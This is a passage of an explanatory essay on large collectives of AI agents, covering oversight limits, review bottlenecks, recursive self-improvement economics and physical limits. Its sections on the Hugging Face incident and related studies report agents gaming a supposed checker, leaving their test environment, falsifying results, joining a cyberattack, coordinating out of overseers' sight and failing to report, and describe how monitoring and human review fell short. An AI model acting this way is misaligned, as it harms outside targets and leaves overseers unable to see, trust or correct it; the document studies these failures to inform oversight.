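Dai assumes that the AI copies in the giant company will want what their owner wants. If they sometimes don't, the owner has to notice and step in. Internal control means that the agents in a collective serve its goal, and Williamson's control loss weakens it. Human control means that people can find out what the collective is doing and can change or stop it. A collective can have either without the other. If agents ignore their orchestrator and overwrite one another's work, internal control is poor, but someone can still switch them off. Human control has failed if agents cooperate smoothly on something nobody asked for, even though their internal control is good.

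A shared reward doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate, even if they are copies of one model. Zarov and colleagues tested this on the model they had trained to work in companies of its own copies. In one game, each of eight agents chose between a guaranteed four tokens and a joint hunt that paid more, but only if at least six took part. During training, the share that chose the hunt fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' reasoning focused more on the risk of relying on others, but didn't become more selfish. In another game, agents could contribute to a common pool. By the end of training, when nobody could punish low contributions, they gave about half of what they had. When somebody could, they gave 94–97%. Copies may therefore need rules and enforcement, much as employees do.

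### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Because of flaws in the test, many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they began looking for ways to cheat. Some found a place to leave one another messages and later left their test environment. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

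The group organised itself quickly and then developed a partial hierarchy. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the next morning, one agent had passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator, though nobody had appointed it. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

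The agents also invented rules for sharing things:

- An agent could put a "hold" on a shared file or veto another agent's plan. When the owner of one file went silent, a teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and then took over. This didn't always work. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step.
- Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes after the main list of messages had become inconveniently long.
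- After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically.

Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but teach the others something. Recruiters for these experiments looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out, and sometimes pressured them. This division of labour made sense for the group, since an agent with an impossible task had little to lose.

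Most of this work aimed to deceive a program that the agents thought would check how they had solved their tasks, though METR understands that OpenAI wasn't using one. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the program there. Once the attack looked promising, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in, and a few took charge and assigned parts of it to others. Many recognised that this was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

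None of them alerted a human. METR's search of the records found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. The agents did sometimes restrain one another, but they treated the group itself as the authority. One agent wanted to email a real researcher to ask for access to data and first asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

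Human control failed partly because information didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI dates the first message of this kind to May 12, during a training run. An internal team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the affected system, which erased the messages. Agents in the next round of tests were communicating again by July 8.

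This doesn't show that any thousand agents would do the same. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Training was also a likely source of their cooperation. Understanding AI reports that, according to Noam Brown, OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them messaging tools. An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that such training could explain why agents accepted assignments from one another, but METR didn't investigate this.

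### Groups that behave worse than their members

The incident has no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether the same agents would have behaved better alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for its older model Claude Opus 4.1.

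In ten of the tasks, a consulting firm made up of agents wrote a proposal for a client. These tasks were based on cases in which American federal agencies had penalised companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a team of agents wrote software. The comparison was a single agent with the same model. In the consulting tasks, this agent had to imagine a discussion among the same roles before it wrote its report.

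The organisations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, meaning how well they followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. A language model graded the ethics of the consulting proposals from 1 to 7, and the organisations scored 2.92 points lower. This was partly because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also preferred the single agents' work, giving it an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the organisations.

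Shen and colleagues read the records of the runs to find out why. When a manager divided a task, agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, tended to consider only that job. A single agent considered the whole problem and always reasoned about ethics. In one software task, the agents had to recommend news articles, and the researchers had made false stories attract more views. Single agents usually added fixed rules that filtered out suspicious articles, while the teams almost never did.

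Other agents in the group often failed to correct the problem. In the consulting firms, agents that raised ethical concerns got no response, and their colleagues then stopped emailing them. One agent's refusal stops the work only if the others can't do it without that agent. In the news task, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the strategy.

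These explanations come from reading examples, so they are less certain than the scores. The gap also depends on the model and the task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks (from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1) and in a sepsis treatment task, but it stayed the same size in the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups, and organisations of GPT-5-mini agents often couldn't send emails in the right format.

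The study provides little evidence about growth. Shen and colleagues tried 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents and found that the gap didn't depend strongly on how the agents were organised. Dividing the work at all may matter more than the number of agents. A developer still can't test one agent and assume a team of its copies will behave equally well.

### Agents that refuse but don't report

Zarov and colleagues tested their Avalon model on three scenarios modelled on the Hugging Face incident. In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, engineers faced pressure to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, other agents urged them to join a cyberattack. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times at each of ten points in training.

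No agent took control from the committee or joined the attack, and at every point at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. Reporting the problem to people outside the group was less common.

| Scenario | Reported at training step 50 | Reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | 100% of runs | at most 7% from step 100 |
| Falsified safety report | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 53% at step 200 |
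| Cyberattack | 77% of runs | 0–3% from step 150, 0% from step 186 |

In the safety report scenario, the drop in reporting was temporary, and the difference between the first and last measurements is not statistically significant. In the other two scenarios, reporting never recovered. The agents mostly still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered telling the evaluation team in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, and in 70% at step 200.

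Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they say that their experiments don't isolate the cause. They had no single agent trained on the same tasks for comparison, so the decline may have nothing to do with working in groups. Other researchers have found that single agents also report less when tasks become more complex or offer other options. While agents became less likely to report problems to an outsider during training, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

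Reporting matters more as a collective grows, because a harmful action can go ahead even if almost every member refuses to take part. Suppose that each engineer independently refuses to sign off on a dangerous product 99% of the time, and that the product needs only one signature. It would be approved 1% of the time with one engineer and 63% of the time with 100, unless one of the other 99 reports the attempt.

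### What an overseer has to be able to distinguish

In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer in the study of control systems, stated a limit on any attempt to control something. His law of requisite variety is often summed up as "only variety can destroy variety", where variety is the number of different states something can be in.

Suppose that a dial can drift from its correct setting by 0 to 11 notches, and an operator has three buttons, which turn it back by 0, 4 or 8 notches. If the dial drifts by 5, the operator presses 4 and leaves it one notch off. With the best use of the buttons, the dial always ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 notches off. The operator can't do better than four possible results, because each button can correct only one of the 12 drifts to any given setting. In general,

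possible results ≥ possible disturbances / possible responses

Twelve buttons would be enough to correct every drift only if the operator could see the dial. An operator who sees only whether the drift is more or less than six notches can make use of only two buttons, one for each observation, which leaves at least six possible results. Control therefore depends on what the overseer can observe as well as do.

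The number of possible states of a collective increases quickly as it grows. If each agent is either doing its job or not, ten agents have 1,024 combinations and 20 have more than a million. Larger collectives also produce more messages. The agents in the Hugging Face incident produced about 14,000 messages and files a day. Someone who reads one every 30 seconds for eight hours gets through 960, or about 7%. The table gives the chance that this person sees at least one message about a particular plan if they choose what to read at random.

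| Messages about the plan that day | 14,000 messages in total | 140,000 messages in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 51% | 7% |
| 50 | 97% | 29% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 97% |

Someone who reads a sample of the agents' messages can notice a project that hundreds of them discuss, but can easily miss an arrangement between a few. If the collective grows tenfold and the sample stays the same size, agents must discuss a plan about ten times as much for the reader to have the same chance of noticing it. The reader may also see a message without understanding it.

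Many states of a collective call for the same response, so Ashby's law doesn't require an overseer to match the collective message for message. Switching the system off works for nearly all states, and the limit above doesn't apply because the off switch produces the same result whatever has gone wrong. However, it also stops all useful work. An overseer can also limit what agents can do, for example by giving them fewer tools, so that fewer things can go wrong. Overseers need a great variety of responses only when they want to control a large collective in detail.

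### Review as a bottleneck

Software companies already have to decide how much of this work people should do. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

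The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Approvals without any comment roughly doubled. If these percentages refer to the same periods as the totals, then for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, the number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

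Some reviews may have become shallower, but a silent approval can also mean that the change was fine or that an automated review had already caught the faults. People also still examined AI's work. After the mandate, pull requests written by AI received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from a first human review to acceptance. The figures show that review became less complete, but they don't measure how much harm this did.

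Programmers disagree about human review of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees it as an obstacle to faster work and another that wants people to stay accountable for every step. The software company StrongDM has gone furthest toward eliminating human review, and its instructions to agents forbid it.

Whether a large collective can be kept under control depends mostly on the cost of reviewing its work. If a person needs one hour to review 20 hours of an agent's work, one person can keep up with 20 agents that work the same hours. A thousand agents need 50 reviewers, and 10,000 need 500. A company that can't afford that many reviewers has to review less of the work or let AI review it.

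AI reviewers are fast enough, but copies of one model may all overlook the same faults. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. Adding review in simple ways did not close the ethics gap.

### Risks that depend on size

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) groups the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven factors that make them more likely. Some of these factors, such as unequal information and lack of trust, can cause trouble between any two agents. Three others depend more directly on the number of agents.

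Network effects result from who is connected to whom. If each agent passes a false claim to two others who haven't heard it, the claim reaches more than a thousand agents after nine rounds. In a group of ten, everyone has heard it after three.

Agents can destabilise a collective by reacting to one another in ways that reinforce an initial change. Too many agents using a system at once can also bring it down, even if each agent's use would be harmless alone. On July 4, OpenAI's agents made so many requests to a shared software service that it failed. The failure was useful because it led to the security investigation.

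Emergent agency means a group acts as though it had abilities or aims of its own. METR believes the agents on the board reached some results that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. It also warns that it is hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found the general way of cheating that most of them were looking for.

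Size can also reduce some risks. A larger group is more likely to include an agent that notices a problem, but this helps only if the others listen. Conformity makes that less likely, and so does a structure that lets agents route messages around anyone who objects.

### Whether written messages make oversight easier

Many security researchers think large collectives are already too hard to monitor. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND told CBS News that the abilities of such groups are ahead of people's ability to monitor and supervise them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, is more confident that people can stay in control by regulating who has access to the technology and what they do with it.

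A collective might also be easier to inspect than one very capable model. Much of what happens inside a model consists of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Agents that cooperate have to tell one another what they are doing, and if they do so in words, they leave a record. METR's investigation gives this considerable support. METR could trace nearly any message to the agent that wrote it, work out who had given orders to whom, and follow the spread of an idea such as the mailboxes. The agents often stated in their reasoning that they were doing something they shouldn't.

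The record was hard to use, however. Agents wrote in dense abbreviations that made little sense without context. A small part of their communication took place elsewhere. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 individual records contained results that agents had falsified, although METR found only obvious, small-scale tests and can't rule out that it missed subtler ones.

Many records were also millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computation. These agents once overlooked a large amount of data, and another time invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about.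 One failed to make clear that an action it described was plainly malicious and deceptive. The model that did the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident.

Written messages therefore help most in later investigations, when people know what to look for and have time to check important passages themselves. They help less while a collective is running. They would also become less useful if agents began to exchange internal states instead of text, as Patel expects, because people would have much less to read.

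If agents are supposed to work alone, an overseer who detects them communicating has a reason to stop them even without reading the messages, however many agents there are. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, before the attack, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The people on call decided that the test didn't need to stop.

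## Would more AI researchers speed up AI progress without limit?

How much time people have to improve oversight depends on how fast the agents improve. AI companies already use agents to do AI research. Some of that research produces software that lets the same chips run more agents, which can then do more research. The statistician I. J. Good claimed in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Whether he was right depends largely on how much a second thousand researchers would add to the work of the first thousand.

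People usually call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. METR's note *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that some writers use the term for any feedback from better models to further improvements. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or to keep it going without people. In their paper, Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom wrote the note, avoid using it as a technical term and ask how strong the feedback is.

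### The growth model

Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how many equally able agents a fixed stock of chips can run. Let *L* be the number of researchers, whether people or agents. In the standard model, software improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 − *β*) × *L*^*λ*

where *c* is a constant that sets the overall speed. The parallelisability exponent *λ* describes how well researchers work side by side: *N* of them make progress *N*^*λ* times as fast as one. With *λ* = 0.5, 10,000 agents work 100 times as fast as one agent, and with *λ* = 0.7 about 630 times as fast. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* takes 2^*β* times as long as the one before.

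Once agents do all the research, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of software is proportional to

*A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Each doubling of the software then speeds up research by a factor of 2^*λ*, because there are twice as many researchers, and slows it down by a factor of 2^*β*, because the next ideas are harder. If *λ* is larger than *β*, every doubling comes sooner than the last. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if *λ* is smaller, growth slows down. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

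| | *λ* = 0.7, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7 months | 21 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3 months | 42 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 20 years |

In the left column, the doublings speed up so much that an infinite number would fit into 7.7 years. Physical limits would stop the process long before that. In the right column, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

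*The AI explosion might never happen* states the same threshold using a single number, *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. An explosion needs *r* above 1, and the loop fizzles below 1. If research grows steadily, *r* equals *λ*/*β*, which is 1.4 in the left column and 0.7 in the right.

A loop that fizzles can still produce a lot of progress first. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 human researchers with a million equally able agents. With *λ* = 0.5, research immediately becomes about 32 times as fast. If *β* is 0.7, growth slows from then on, but the ten doublings that take 20 years in the table would take about eight months. Growth would return to its old speed only after 25 doublings. So for the next few years, the size of this first jump may matter more than which side of the threshold the loop is on. This calculation assumes that *λ* stays at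 0.5 for a million agents, but nobody has run anywhere near that many on one research problem.

### What the forecasts of an explosion assume

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Trammell explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the usual evidence for this is historical. If software doubled three times while research doubled twice, *r*, the ratio of *λ* to *β*, would be 1.5, and the feedback should cause explosive growth once software can supply the researchers. This method is useful because it gives the ratio without anyone having to measure *λ* or *β*.

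Ramez Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) compares the assumptions behind several forecasts. Eth and Davidson's illustrative model assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which corresponds to *λ* = 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling "effective research labor" makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which implies a *λ* of about 1.4 (2^1.38 ≈ 2.6). The loop would then explode unless each doubling of the software made the next one more than 2.6 times as hard.

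An exponent above 1 is hard to defend if it describes only the number of researchers. Two equal labs that never duplicate each other's work make progress twice as fast as one. To do better, researchers have to make one another more productive, for example by specialising. The exponent is easier to defend if "effective" labour also includes better researchers, but then we can't use it to estimate what another thousand copies of the same agent would add.

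Some forecasts need a much lower *λ*. Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, describes a workforce of AI agents more than 100,000 times as large as the few hundred researchers at a leading AI company, and suggests they could make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year. With a workforce that large, an initial tenfold speed-up requires a *λ* of only 0.2. If *β* is larger than 0.2, however, progress would slow during the year, and achieving the full ten years of progress would require a higher *λ* or faster agents.

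Agents will probably think faster than people. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two, and says there could soon be billions of agents that think much faster than people. Neither more agents nor faster thinking makes an experiment run faster, but faster thinking avoids the losses that *λ* measures. With *λ* = 0.4, having 50 times as many agents speeds up research by a factor of less than five, while agents that think 50 times as fast finish the same thinking in a fiftieth of the time.

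### The case for logarithmic returns

Naam thinks these forecasts expect far too much from additional agents. If output grows as a power of the number of researchers, each doubling of output takes four times as many researchers with an exponent of 0.5 and 1,024 times as many with an exponent of 0.1. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount of output. Naam concludes that the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic or even weaker returns.

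Research can't keep accelerating if the returns to adding researchers are logarithmic. Suppose research gains one unit of speed each time the number of researchers doubles. Going from 1,024 researchers to 2,048 raises the speed from 10 units to 11, or by 10%, but going from one million to two million raises it by only 5%. If each doubling of the software makes the next one 8% harder, research speeds up until there are about 6,000 researchers, then slows down. Any fixed percentage increase in difficulty eventually slows research, because the percentage gain in speed from doubling the researchers keeps shrinking.

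A blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, makes a similar argument about the intelligence of a single machine. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its level at time *T* is roughly *T* log *T*, barely faster than linear growth. The post suggests that designing better machines may have diminishing returns, as in chess.

In an earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam had estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He also warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. By his figures, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If tokens measured research labour and experiments measured progress, *λ* would be about 0.1.

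They don't measure these things well. Agents may have used the tokens to design better experiments, and the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free. Much of the increase was also recent. A chart from OpenAI that Willison reproduces shows that the median researcher spent almost nothing on agents in February 2026, about $150 a day in early July and about $600 a day in late August, so the extra spending had little time to affect results.

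Naam's evidence from team experiments has a different weakness. Many of the experiments measure a score that can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink near the top. Suppose that one agent solves half of the problems, and that the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow as the square root of the number of agents. Ten agents then solve 76%, a hundred solve 91% and a thousand solve 97%. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, so the score's growth looks slower than logarithmic even though the odds follow a power law.

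Final scores also don't measure speed, which is what *λ* describes. In Zhan and colleagues' pandoc test, 128 agents were about three times as fast as 8, so *λ* was about 0.4 over that range. This is a rough figure from half-hourly checks of one programming task, but it's a power law that the final scores would never have suggested. The exponents discussed so far imply very different things about 10,000 researchers:

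| Basis | *λ* | Speed of 10,000 researchers compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tokens and experiments | 0.1 | 2.5 times |
| First-year forecast in Situational Awareness | 0.2 | 6 times |
| Time to pass 30% of the pandoc tests | 0.4 | 40 times |
| Eth and Davidson | 1 | 10,000 times |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.4 | about 330,000 times |

The two highest exponents are assumptions and the two taken from data are much lower, so Naam seems right that the models of an explosion overestimate how much adding researchers alone would speed up progress. But he has not shown that returns are logarithmic. His better argument may be that AI research needs new concepts, and that many parallel agents are less useful for finding these than for searching among known options. The Navier–Stokes run is a possible counterexample, though nobody knows how much its 10,000 agents contributed.

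### A ceiling on parallel research

Under a power law, software could double in ten minutes with enough researchers, for any *λ* above zero, however small. Trammell, who heads the economics team at the research institute Epoch AI, considers this implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over, and no number of them could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools.

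Trammell starts from the fact that a second identical factory doubles output, while a second team that writes the same paper adds no knowledge. He therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelisation technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the ability to use them at once. If a company has a million agents but its tools can keep only 10,000 usefully busy, the other 990,000 add nothing until the tools improve.

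The outcome then depends on how fast that ability grows:

- If it grows at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard model still holds.
- If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the level of technology, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it grows only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

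This weakens the historical argument for an explosion. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them, so we can't tell from past data where the ceiling is. The data can still count against an explosion, because in his model too, the feedback loop dies out if software has improved more slowly than the amount of research has grown.

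Trammell argues that no company could have enough chips to avoid the problem by trying everything at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers have to choose what to try, and the choice depends on earlier results. Training a model is also a long chain of computations, each using the result of the one before. Extra chips let a company run more of these chains at once, but shortening a chain takes faster chips or better methods.

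Trammell expects that easy copying and knowledge sharing among agents will raise the ceiling, perhaps suddenly, but not remove it. He also mentions gains that don't depend on the number of agents. Agents could get better at choosing which experiments to run, and they presumably wouldn't leave to found a competitor. Copies of one model now share too many biases. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. But developers may eventually be able to make a group of agents more varied than any human team.

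METR's two economists list other reasons why an acceleration might fade. Data, computing power or experiments might run short, or agents might become very good at AI research without improving much at anything else. The economists don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their estimates of the model's parameters very loose, and are least certain about how much a more capable AI model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

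### Research that agents can't yet do

The growth model assumes that agents can do the whole job of a researcher. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and access to graphics chips. The original researchers then judged the agents' papers as they would a submission.

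MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, failed to abandon bad approaches, lost track of their instructions and budget, and did not respond creatively when a study design proved flawed.

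A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol in its "ultra" setting, gave similar results. OpenAI says that in this setting several agents work on different parts of a task in parallel, so using a collective evidently didn't solve the problem. But two papers are a small sample, authors may be harsh judges of a rival attempt at their own question, and stronger models have since come out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates GPT-5.6 Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

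If people still have to supply the judgement, they become the bottleneck. Jacky Liang (2026) divides a task into small decisions, of which a share *ν* are new to the agent and need a person. If *ν* is 5% and every decision takes equally long, then by Amdahl's law even infinitely fast agents can't finish the project more than 20 times as fast. Better agents reduce human work, but in Liang's model it still doubles when the project doubles in size, unless the need for human judgement disappears. Thousands of agents would therefore speed up research only a little while *ν* stayed at 5%, but far more once it reached zero. This may be why recent research output is a poor guide to what full automation would do.

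Even full automation might produce the wrong kind of progress. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data models need to practise most things. Programming is an exception because the code on the internet is the work itself. For negotiating contracts or running companies, there is no comparable record of the work, only writing about it. Agents shut in a data centre could keep raising their scores on tests of such skills without getting better at the skills. Some of the missing data, such as what customers will want from a product that doesn't exist yet, can't be simulated because it depends on choices that nobody has made.

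Reed's argument is more convincing for general ability than for *A* as defined above. Agents can immediately measure whether a change lets the same chips run more agents, so the loop could improve efficiency even if it didn't improve negotiation. Reed calls his claims bombastic and concedes that models may learn to generalise better from the practice they get.

### Organisation as the source of growth

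Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the assumption made so far that intelligence is a quantity a company can increase. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways for many minds to work together, not from better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy, but the system worked anyway. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people and far more agents working in changing combinations, with no single mind at the top.

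Their experimental evidence comes from inside individual models. Evans and Agüera y Arcas, with other researchers, found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 argue with themselves as they think, questioning and checking one point of view from another. These internal conversations emerged from training that rewarded only correct answers, and strengthening them made the models more accurate. However, today's models hold a single conversation, while good human groups also have specialists, hierarchies and planned disagreement. Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents.

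This finding can also support the opposite conclusion, because if one model can hold a useful debate with itself, a developer may get much of the benefit of a group without running one. The historical argument doesn't show how large the next gain will be or how soon it will come, and some of the earlier transitions took thousands of years. Still, it is a reason to doubt that *λ* is constant. In Trammell's terms, an institution is a parallelisation technology, and a better one would let more agents work together usefully.

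Training models alongside other agents, as OpenAI now sometimes does, could have a similar effect. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown still compared AIs to cavemen in June 2025, meaning that they lacked cooperation and civilisation. Most of the published team experiments used models that may never have been trained this way, so the exponents from those experiments could be too low for later models.

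### Measuring the exponents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring how much progress they make. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model whose training programmers try to make more efficient. It would be better to record how long each group takes to reach the same improvement than to compare final scores, because this measures speed directly and avoids a ceiling on the score. Suppose that one agent needs 1,000 hours, ten need 316, and the three theories below fit both results:

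| Agents | *λ* stays at 0.5 | *λ* = 0.5, but at most 50 agents are useful | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 10 | 316 hours | 316 hours | 316 hours |
| 100 | 100 hours | 141 hours | 188 hours |
| 1,000 | 32 hours | 141 hours | 134 hours |

A test with ten agents can't distinguish between these theories, and a test with a thousand can't distinguish between the last two. The experiment therefore needs collectives of several sizes, and several runs at each size, because one lucky discovery could change the result. It also needs more than one kind of problem, since AI research includes both tasks that split easily and sequential tasks. Kim and colleagues found that collectives did worse than one agent on sequential tasks.

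Measuring *λ* would still leave *β* unknown. To estimate *β*, the researchers could keep the number of agents fixed and start some groups from an early version of the NanoGPT program and others from one that people have already improved many times. If the next 10% improvement took the second set much longer, ideas would be quickly getting harder to find. Finally, someone would have to try the agents' improvements on a large model and on work outside the test, since Reed predicts that many would not carry over.

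AI companies could supply the remaining data from their own records. METR's economists say that these companies have recently published useful data on how AI affects their research but could release much more. The most informative data would be the number of agents, the chips available for experiments and the rate of improvement, all over the same months.

If research speed kept rising in proportion to the number of agents into the thousands, Eth and Davidson's assumption would look sound. If it levelled off, the researchers could repeat the test with better coordination tools. A higher plateau would support Trammell and Evans and colleagues, and the next question would be how fast such tools improve. If several serious attempts failed to raise the plateau, Naam would probably be right that the limit lies in the research problems themselves.

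## What limits do physics and hardware set?

Hardware limits a collective even when thousands of agents can usefully share a research problem. The chips they run on take up space and send signals at a finite speed, which limits how closely the agents can work together. The supply of power, chips and memory limits how many agents anyone can run.

### Distance and thinking time

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space, so it crosses a site 1 km wide in 5 microseconds (millionths of a second). The table shows how many tokens a model could write while it waits for a reply, if it writes one every 10 milliseconds and the recipient replies as soon as the message arrives.

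| Distance | Round trip | Tokens written in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km, across a site | 0.01 milliseconds | 0.001 |
| 10,000 km, between continents | 100 milliseconds | 10 |
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 260 |
| Earth to Mars at its closest | 6 minutes | 36,000 |
| Earth to Mars at its farthest | 45 minutes | 270,000 |

Agents can make a decision together if the communication delay between them is short compared with the time they have to decide. Agents on different continents can agree on who edits which file, because each step of their work takes seconds and a reply takes a tenth of a second. An agent steering a vehicle on Mars has to avoid a cliff by itself, but it can plan next month's route with agents on Earth.

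Delays add up when a decision takes many rounds of messages. A procedure that tolerates 333 faulty agents can need 334 rounds. If each round takes as long as a one-way signal, 334 rounds take 17 seconds over 10,000 km of fibre, but 17 hours to five days between Earth and Mars.

The chips that run a single model have to be much closer together than the members of a collective do. A model computes each token in layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before. Suppose a model has 120 layers and its chips exchange results twice per layer. If it writes a token in 10 milliseconds, each exchange can take at most 42 microseconds on average, and a signal travels about 8 km in that time. If the chips were 1,000 km apart, signal travel alone would take 1.2 seconds per token.

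Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the limits on very large computers, compares the delay with the speed of the parts:

*S* = length / (signal speed × time per processing step)

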